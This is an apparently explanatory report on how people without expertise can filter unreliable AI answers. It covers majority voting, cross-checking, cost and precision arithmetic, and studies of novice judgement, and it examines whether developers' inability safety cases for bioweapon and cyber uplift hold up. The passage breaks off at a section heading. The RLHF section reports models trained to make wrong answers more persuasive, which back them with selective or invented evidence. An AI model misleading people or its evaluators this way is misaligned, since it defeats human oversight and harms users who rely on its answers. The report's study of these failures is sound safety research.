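# Filtering unreliable AI answers without domain expertise

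## Why do arguments for a model's safety assume that novices cannot spot its errors?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent prose whether or not the answer is right. The companies that build the most capable models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. When a model does badly on these tests, the company can argue that it is safe because it is not capable enough to do much harm. This argument often depends on the assumption that the model gets some answers right and many wrong, and that only an expert could tell which are which, so a novice would not know which advice to follow.

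However, people can easily test an answer without knowing the subject. They can ask again, ask a different model, have one model criticise another, or look the answer up. If these methods work well enough, a model's mistakes offer less protection than they seem to.

### How an inability argument works

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose that AI developers borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It includes the conditions under which the argument holds and the objective the system has to meet, such as a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

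Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments for a model's safety into four families and illustrate them with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm vouches for its safety (deference). In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not do the harm, or help anyone do it, even without any restrictions. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and observe that developers largely relied on it, whether or not they spelled it out.

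In the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues give, a red team (testers who play the attacker) first lists strategies users could follow to cause a catastrophe with the model. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a model that fails them should be unable to carry out the strategies. The developer shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task done well. The developer must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will keep failing while it is in use. Finally, the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with real users at finding strategies.

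Clymer and colleagues call that last step difficult to justify, because users can wrap a model in other software, known as scaffolding, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task. They say the developer should therefore show a margin of safety large enough to cover the difference between the red team's scaffolding and the best scaffolding. A script that asks a model the same question forty times and counts the answers is a simple form of scaffolding, so the framework already covers simple checks like this under that step.

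Goemans and colleagues apply the structure to computer attacks. Each of their threat scenarios combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a person without technical skill looking for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are Capture-the-Flag puzzles, in which the solver searches for a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Ideally, the developer measures how well people at different skill levels do on the puzzles without the model, uses those results to set a pass mark, and then tests the model against it.

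Arguments for a model's safety have to rule out uplift, which is the improvement in what a person can achieve with the model over what they could achieve with other available tools, such as web search. Studies differ on how much improvement counts and what they compare it with. Goemans and colleagues count a model as uplifting a technical non-expert if it raises that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. *LLM novice uplift on dual-use in silico biology tasks* measures only whether people do better with a model than with internet-only resources. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model) measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on how much uplift for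 a novice is meaningful.

### The four premises

Suppose a developer finds that a model makes many mistakes on a dangerous task and concludes that it gives no meaningful uplift. Written out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. The model's answers on the task are unreliable.
2. The user needs answers that are mostly right.
3. Sorting the right answers from the wrong ones takes expertise in the field.
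4. People who have that expertise gain little from the model.

Novices get answers they cannot sort, experts get answers they did not need, and so nobody gains much.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and it becomes harder to defend as models improve. Ho and Berg (2025) found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models had already surpassed human experts on most public question sets in biology. On long, open-ended work, however, Anthropic's expert testers still complained in 2026 of overconfidence and poor strategic judgement.

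Premise 2 depends on how errors add up. Suppose a task has ten steps and one wrong answer spoils the result. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the user gets through all ten steps about 35% of the time. At 70% per answer, that falls below 3%. The premise is weaker where mistakes are noticeable early and do little harm. For example, someone fixing a dripping tap on a chatbot's advice finds out within minutes whether it worked and can try the next suggestion if it didn't. Anthropic describes the processes it worries about as prone to failure and full of bottlenecks, which supports the premise for those processes.

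OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) states premise 4 almost word for word. OpenAI judged that o1 could help experts with planning, but that the risk was limited because they "already have significant domain expertise". Yet all six biology experts who used o1 over a week found it significantly useful beyond the internet, even though it sometimes gave them wrong details. One would expect this of people who can discard the wrong details. By June 2026 Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is hard to reconcile with premise 4 in its simple form. Specialists in a neighbouring field are also a problem for the premise, since they can probably judge some of the answers and still need many of them.

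Low-effort checks directly challenge the remaining premise, premise 3. If novices can sort the answers without relying on expertise, they can end up with mostly correct ones even when the model is often wrong. The conclusion would then no longer follow, even if premises 1, 2 and 4 were all true.

### Novices, experts and discernment

A novice is a person without training in the field of the question, whatever their general education. A heart surgeon is a novice about boilers. Discernment is the ability to accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Both halves matter, since someone who rejects everything never falls for an error and never learns anything either. One simple way to put a number on it is:

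discernment = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

A person who accepts every answer or rejects every answer scores 0 on discernment, and a perfect judge scores 1. The discernment gap is the expert's discernment minus the novice's on the same answers.

Experts' discernment can fall well short of 1. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos and asked experts to check the output. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They therefore accepted 90% of the correct outputs and 56% of the errors, a discernment of 0.34. Premise 3 therefore holds only if novices judge poorly and experts do clearly better.

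*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) asked participants to judge whether an image classifier had correctly read written characters, either familiar digits or characters from Kannada, a script of southern India. On a five-point scale of correctness, participants gave misread familiar digits an average of 2.15 and misread Kannada characters 3.15, close to the midpoint, which indicates uncertainty. The overall association between script and correct judgement was statistically significant but small, with a coefficient of 0.11, where 0 means no association. The researchers varied the script, not the participants' expertise, so the result illustrates a discernment gap but does not strictly measure one.

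### How openly do developers state the assumption?

Published work says little about premise 3, though much depends on it. The standard structure in Clymer and colleagues does not address whether the user can recognise a right answer. Their bioweapons example involves a terrorist who asks a chatbot for instructions, but the matching proxy task has no user and tests whether the model scores above 50% on a set of related questions.

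Goemans and colleagues give more attention to the user. Alongside automated tests, they list human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help, and they warn that an inability case is less credible without reliable data from such experiments. Their worked example, however, is an automated test with human oversight.

Developers also tend to test the model alone rather than people using it. By Ho and Berg's count, automatically graded question sets make up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one of seven developers, Anthropic, as having run a human uplift trial. That count may be too strict, since Ho and Berg also mention a trial for Meta's Llama 3. When developers test the model alone, they commonly compare its score with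 those of human experts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI uses the 80th percentile score of a dozen PhD scientists as its warning line on one set of troubleshooting questions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also uses expert scores to mark "threshold levels for concern".

The score of a model tested alone is in effect the score of a user who accepts every answer. Ho and Berg regard poor results on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk. That reading is sound only if a real user could not do much better by choosing among the answers. This is premise 3 again, but here they leave it unstated. When Ho and Berg turn to the people most sceptical of the danger, they weigh two objections, the need for hands-on skill and the need for laboratory access, but they don't consider the need to tell good answers from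 bad.

Developers come closer to this assumption in their written conclusions. OpenAI ruled out non-experts in the case of o1 because they lacked laboratory skills, and did not mention their judgement. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that its Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", as quoted in The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*. The words "for many actors" suggest that some people would have caught the errors, but the sentence does not identify them.

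Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview comes closest to stating this assumption openly. The company cites the model's weakness in strategic judgement and in "hypothesis triage", or telling promising ideas from hopeless ones, and infers that uplift to actors who lack the ability to develop such weapons would be limited. That inference holds only if those actors cannot do the triage either. Anthropic adds that "substantial outside expertise remained necessary" to close the gaps in the plans its testers drew up with the model. The easy checks raise the question of whether that expertise has to come from a person or could come from a second model or a reference book.

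Developers now make narrower claims about what their models cannot do. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help to people with a basic technical background in making known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help towards novel and far more destructive ones. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, according to its *Transparency Hub*. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI similarly treats the model's reasoning version as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Both companies rely on safeguards for models at these levels.

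The inability argument is still used at CB-2, and it still depends on judgement. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree with Anthropic's conclusion but object that most of it depends on the model's failures of judgement and calibration, as assessed by what may be fewer than ten experts. Premise 3 also now has to hold for people whom nobody would ordinarily call novices. In one of the Mythos Preview trials, the participants who fell short were biology PhD graduates, while more specialised experts did better.

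### Four checks that need no expertise

A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. She should not take it without a doctor's approval, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. She has no training in pharmacology, and the chatbot may be wrong.

A novice can ask a model the same question twenty times in separate conversations and take the most frequent answer, a method known as self-consistency. She can also check whether models from different companies agree. She can ask a second model to find faults in the answer, then judge the answer from that criticism. Or she can compare the answer with a published source, such as a package leaflet.

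These checks take minutes and require no knowledge of pharmacology, but each can fail in an obvious way. The model may repeat one mistake twenty times, several models may have learned the same error, a persuasive critique may lead her to reject a right answer, and she may misread the leaflet. So premise 3 is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much of the discernment gap a given check closes.

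One good reply in defence of an inability argument is that the developer's own test may already include this check. If the testers took a majority vote over many samples, the model's score reflects it, and a novice who does the same gains nothing further. Goemans and colleagues ask for this kind of thoroughness, with tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, when the attacker is sophisticated, but they accept a more limited effort for less sophisticated attackers. That is hard to justify for majority voting, because counting answers takes no sophistication.

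The other reply is that a safety case can argue inability from obstacles other than the model's errors. OpenAI's 2024 point about laboratory skills is an example, since cross-checking answers gives a person neither practical skills nor a laboratory. A safety case based on these obstacles could hold even if the checks worked perfectly, but one that relies on the model's mistakes needs evidence that the checks do not work well.

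## How much does a filter have to catch to be useful?

A check can make many mistakes and still help a novice. How much it helps depends mainly on the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. The same two rates describe an expert's judgement, so one can compare the check directly with an expert.

### Precision, coverage and gap closure

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot 100 questions about repairs and it gets 60 right, a base accuracy of 60%. She runs every answer through an easy check that accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, leaving her with 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones. Coverage, the share of answers accepted, is 60%. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is 80%. A plumber who accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones would keep 54 right and 4 wrong, for a coverage of 58% and a precision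 of 93%.

With base accuracy p, and acceptance rates r for right answers and w for wrong ones:

coverage = p × r + (1 − p) × w

precision = (p × r) / coverage

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as precision minus base accuracy. Gap closure is the check's gain divided by the expert's gain. Here the check adds 20 percentage points and the plumber adds 33, so the check closes about 60% of the gap. This figure applies to a user who would otherwise accept every answer. A novice who already notices some errors has less to gain from the check.

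Working with odds makes it easier to see what determines precision. Before any check, the odds that an answer is right are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Accepting an answer multiplies those odds by r/w. This ratio is 2.7 for the check, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, and 9 for the plumber, which raises them to 13.5 to 1. So precision depends on the ratio of the two rates, while discernment is the difference between them. A check that accepted only 8% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones would also reach 80% precision, but the homeowner would get answers to just 6 of her 100 questions.

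AI checkers in mathematics have measured rates fairly close to those in the example. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 maths problems. On average, the models accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At a base accuracy of 60%, those rates would give a precision of 73% and close about 40% of the gap to the plumber. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that another checker accepted about 84% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones on the same problem set, which would give a precision of 79%. It also reports a specialised scoring model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Its precision would be 98%, better than the plumber's, but only 37 questions in 100 would get an answer. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may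 be easier to catch than natural mistakes.

These figures probably overstate how well a novice's checks would work on factual questions. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Anyone can check that a finished Sudoku follows the rules without having solved it, but confirming a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

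Filtering also costs the homeowner something if she can ask only once. She ends up with 48 right answers, whereas accepting everything would have given her 60. Iyengar found the same effect with an AI agent that repairs software. With one attempt per problem, discarding the repairs that an AI checker disliked cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The remedy is to ask again after a rejection. If every new attempt is equally likely to be right, the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most N attempts is:

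precision × (1 − (1 − coverage)^N)

For the homeowner, this is 48% with one attempt, 67% with two and 79% with five. It never exceeds 80%, because once the homeowner accepts a wrong answer, further attempts cannot undo that.

### Choosing how strict to be

Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the minimum score to accept. A risk-coverage curve shows the result of every possible minimum. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes how to draw one for a system that classifies cervical smear images. The researchers keep a given share of the predictions, choosing those with the highest confidence, defer the rest, and record the error rate among those they kept. They repeat this for every share. The error rate, or risk, is one minus precision.

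For the homeowner, the 20 highest-scoring answers might contain one error (5%), the top 50 might contain eight (16%), and all 100 contain 40 (40%). A stricter threshold would lower her error rate by accepting fewer answers, but it wouldn't make the check better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also makes this point.

The area under the curve is the average error over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is a misleading measure of the check, because a more accurate model lowers the area even if the check is no better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that the standard correction does not fully remove the effect of the model's accuracy.

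AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For a yes-or-no check it equals (1 + discernment)/2, which is 0.75 for the check in the example and 0.90 for the plumber. Iyengar's software checker also had an AUROC of 0.75 when ranking attempts at the same problem. Its AUROC rose to 0.79 across different problems because its scores partly reflected how easy each problem was.

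### Ten steps in a row

In the earlier example, a job has ten independent steps that must all be right, and at each step the user keeps asking until an answer passes. Someone who accepts everything finishes correctly 0.6% of the time (0.6 multiplied by itself ten times). This rises to 11% with the check and 49% with the expert. The check closes 60% of the gap between accepting everything and using the expert on a single step, but only about 21% over the whole job.

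According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), if each step succeeds with probability p, one can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with an overall success rate of s. For a 50% chance of success, that is 1.4 steps unfiltered, 3.1 with the check and 9.7 with the expert. A modest difference in accuracy per step therefore makes a large difference to how many steps one can complete, which favours the inability argument. A check that performs well on exam questions may still leave a novice unable to finish a long task.

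The same arithmetic makes a very good check valuable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), language models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. With an error rate of 1% per move, an attempt would normally fail after about a hundred moves. The researchers asked for each move repeatedly, discarded malformed replies, and accepted a move once it led every other by a fixed number of votes. The system finished without an error. This method works only if the right answer is likely at every step and no wrong answer is more likely. Someone must also have already divided the task into tiny steps, which a novice in the field may not be able to do.

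The weakest assumption in the ten-step example is that errors are independent, because a model is usually good at some jobs and bad at others. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right on half of all jobs and 30% on the other half. The average is still 60%, but the user finishes 17% of jobs unfiltered, 33% with the check and 49% with the expert. Over ten steps, the check then closes half of the gap between no filter and the expert, instead of a fifth. Most of the successes come from the easy jobs, where a mediocre check is good enough.

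Data on AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, suggest that the arithmetic is too simple. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If so, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such data cannot establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task were constant or rising.

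Steps can also get harder as errors pile up. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Qwen3-32B, the best model in one test, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its total was correct less than half the time. Models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier ones, except for models that reasoned at length before answering.

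### When failure is visible

If a failed step is obvious and does no damage, as with the dripping tap, the homeowner can try again. Three independent tries at 60% succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). Ten steps with up to three tries each then succeed 52% of the time, slightly better than the expert's 49%, without any check. The model's errors alone therefore don't show that a non-expert can't do the task, because visible failure can replace expertise.

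But tries are rarely independent, because samples from one model share its training. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems in one maths set 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Using the measured solve rate for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. Every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

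How much retries help also varies widely between current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but every time on only 18%, so a user who could recognise success would gain a lot by retrying. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single tries and passed all 20 tries on 47% of the tasks. If each try had had an independent 58% chance of success, it would have passed all 20 on almost none of them. In a smaller test of data analysis, *CausalDS* (2026) found that retries made almost no difference to Astra's success but helped two weaker models substantially. If this pattern holds, retries will help much less as models become more consistent, though users will also need them less.

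Silent failure is worse, because the user stops looking once a wrong answer passes the check. In an extreme case, the model always gets 60 of the homeowner's questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong. She asks again after each rejection, and the check judges each reply independently. Precision falls from 80% after one try to 69% after three. As she keeps asking, it approaches 60%, the model's accuracy without the filter, because the check eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 40 questions.

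Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed a milder version of this in programming. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a more thorough set to find faults the basic tests had missed. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts. On the harder tasks that remained, faulty programs were more likely to pass the basic tests, so the rate of false passes rose with the number of attempts.

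### What a wrong answer costs

Whether 80% precision is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. On average, acting on an accepted answer does more good than harm only if the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one is below the odds that the answer is right. Those odds are 1.5 to 1 with no filter, 4 to 1 with the check and 13.5 to 1 with the expert. For the patient on warfarin, a serious bleed is surely more than four times as bad as a sore knee, so she should ask a pharmacist even if the answer passes the check.

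Stroebl and colleagues measured how penalties for accepting faulty programs affect retries. They awarded one point for a correct program, deducted between zero and eight points for a faulty one that passed the basic tests, and gave nothing if no program passed. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they deducted nothing for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

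Rejecting a right answer is sometimes worse than accepting a wrong one. *One-Sided Verification* considers scientific discovery, where valid solutions are rare and a human expert reviews whatever the filter passes. A lenient filter makes sense there because the expert can still remove the errors, but a novice working alone has no such reviewer.

The time lost to failed attempts matters for whole projects too. Suppose the user can see at the end that a ten-step job has failed, and can start again with each attempt independent of the last. She needs about nine attempts on average with the check and about two with the expert. The extra attempts are an annoyance if the job is an afternoon's plumbing, but if each attempt takes a month, the project takes about nine months instead of two.

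### As the model improves

Suppose the acceptance rates stay the same while base accuracy changes:

| Base accuracy | Precision with check | Precision with expert | Gap closure | Ten steps, unfiltered | Ten steps, check | Ten steps, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 79% | 47% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 93% | 60% | 0.6% | 11% | 49% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 68% | 35% | 66% | 88% |

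On a single answer, the expert's lead over a novice with the check shrinks from 26 percentage points to 13 and then to 3 as the AI becomes more accurate. Over ten independent steps, the lead is still 22 points at 90% accuracy, but the novice with the check succeeds two times in three. The argument that AI errors will keep novices from succeeding therefore weakens quickly in this range, even if the check doesn't improve.

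However, the acceptance rates may change. Iyengar looked at faulty programs by 17 models and found that the share passing the basic tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which passed the tests were more often faulty when a weak model had written them. Both results can hold because strong models write far fewer faulty programs, but their faults are harder to catch. If the check in the example accepted 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, its precision at 90% base accuracy would fall from 96% to 92%, and it would close only about a quarter of the gap, assuming the expert found the errors no harder to spot. A developer who has measured a check on one model therefore needs to measure it again on the next model.

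## How well do people without expertise judge AI answers unaided?

A low-effort check is worth using only if it separates right answers from wrong ones better than a novice can by reading them. In experiments, people without expertise in the subject tell them apart only slightly better than chance. They accept most of what a chatbot tells them, and many of the answers they reject are right.

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 people online and gave each 40 questions that a language model had answered. Some were multiple-choice exam questions and others were trivia. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

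When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for each of the three models, where 0.5 is guessing. A yes-or-no judgement with the same AUROC would have a discernment of about 0.2. The models' own confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, was a much better guide. Its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.78, but most of that information did not reach participants through the explanations.

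On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. The model was right on only 39% of the questions where they overruled it, compared with about half overall, so they had some sense of where it was weak. But the answers they chose instead were right on only 33% of those questions, so they would have done better to keep the model's answers.

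### What novices go by

A homeowner who knows little about boilers can't check a chatbot's advice against her own knowledge, so she has to judge it by how it reads. Fluent, detailed and confident advice sounds expert. When the advice comes from a person, those qualities are some evidence of expertise, since a plumber who doesn't understand a problem tends to hesitate or stay vague. They are much less informative when it comes from a language model, which can explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

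In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The barest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling whether those answers were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the barest version.

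Participants sensibly trusted an answer more when the model wrote that it was sure and less when it wrote that it was not. However, models don't normally express doubt where they are likely to be wrong.

Plausibility is a weak guide to whether an answer is correct. An answer seems plausible when it fits what the reader already believes, and a novice's beliefs about a subject are often mistaken. Novices are therefore most likely to miss errors that match their own misconceptions.

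### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

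In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot about half the time. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a discernment of 0.13. People with no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong. Participants who got more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

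Anyone can check the price of the ball with simple arithmetic, so errors in these puzzles should be easier to catch than errors in answers to a novice's usual questions, such as those about medicine or plumbing. But the researchers chose wrong answers that people find tempting, which makes them harder to catch than typical errors.

A careful novice could also say that she doesn't know. In filter terms, she would give up coverage to protect precision. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when a chatbot is at hand. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

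In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the chatbot and 6% with it. When the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, the share they declined fell from 35% to 1%. Among participants whose pay did not depend on accuracy, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% with the chatbot. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Participants with the chatbot attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have answered correctly alone.

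Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. However, they did not vary fluency, and they note that trust in AI could also explain the result. The study tested only whether people accept wrong answers, since the chatbot gave almost no right ones. They add that people might behave differently with a chatbot that is usually right.

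Chatbot training may make errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings. An answer can get a high rating because it is right or merely because it looks right. To test how much this matters, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They earned more if they chose correctly.

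The training barely improved the model's accuracy but made its errors much more persuasive. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one form of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. In the first case, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model often supported its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with computer programs, where the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, so this kind of training can remove the signs of error that readers rely on.

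Later experiments have tested finished chatbots. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, which suggests that errors remain persuasive. But Shaw and Nave did not compare the same model before and after RLHF, so their result cannot show how much of the problem comes from training. The three-minute limit in the 2024 experiment may have exaggerated the effect, since each passage was several thousand words long.

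### Rejecting right answers

Rejecting good advice can also hurt a novice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

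When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

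Some of this loss had nothing to do with judging answers. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked information the model needed. Checking the answer afterwards doesn't remove this obstacle for novices.

The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. In roughly half of those conversations, the user's final list still included none. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed 1.3, of which 38.7% were right, so picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate.

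Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient. Using the same chatbots, this model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. It probably benefited from its own medical knowledge, but the result suggests that a novice might do better by letting a second model do some of the judging.

### Do incentives, warnings or training help?

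Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments to see what makes people more or less careful. One gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The other paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The table shows how often participants followed the chatbot's answer when they consulted the chatbot.

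| Conditions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.13 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.06 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.05 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.08 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.35 |

Payment and feedback together greatly improved participants' judgment. Participants rejected more wrong answers and also accepted slightly more right ones, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback. Under time pressure, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but the difference from the untimed group was not statistically significant.

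Much of the gain probably came from people working harder on the puzzles. On the one puzzle that participants had to solve without the chatbot, payment and feedback raised the success rate from 42% to 64%. More effort helps with these puzzles, but a patient on warfarin who doesn't know how the drugs interact can't work out whether ibuprofen is safe by thinking harder.

Payment alone helped less on the film questions, where effort makes little difference. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for a right answer, deducted ten cents for a wrong one, and gave nothing for "I don't know". With these incentives, participants who had the chatbot consulted it less, and their share of right answers rose by five to seven percentage points in each of three experiments, but only to 14% to 17%. People without the chatbot got 27% or more right. Even when reminded of the payment on every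 question, participants with the chatbot declined to answer only 7% or 8% of the time.

A general warning that chatbots make mistakes doesn't identify which answers are wrong. It may lead readers to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which would lower coverage without improving discernment. A warning attached to particular answers could help more. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases from their second experiment in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing which option was correct. Someone who can ask again or look elsewhere might benefit more from the warning.

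There is less evidence on training. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how and when language models fail would make them more willing to say they don't know. Shaw and Nave came closest to training participants in these experiments by giving them feedback after each puzzle, which let them discover that the chatbot was often wrong. A novice who uses AI advice to fix a dripping tap gets similar feedback by seeing whether the drip stops, but one who asks a legal question may never find out whether the answer was right.

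### Some novices judge much better than others

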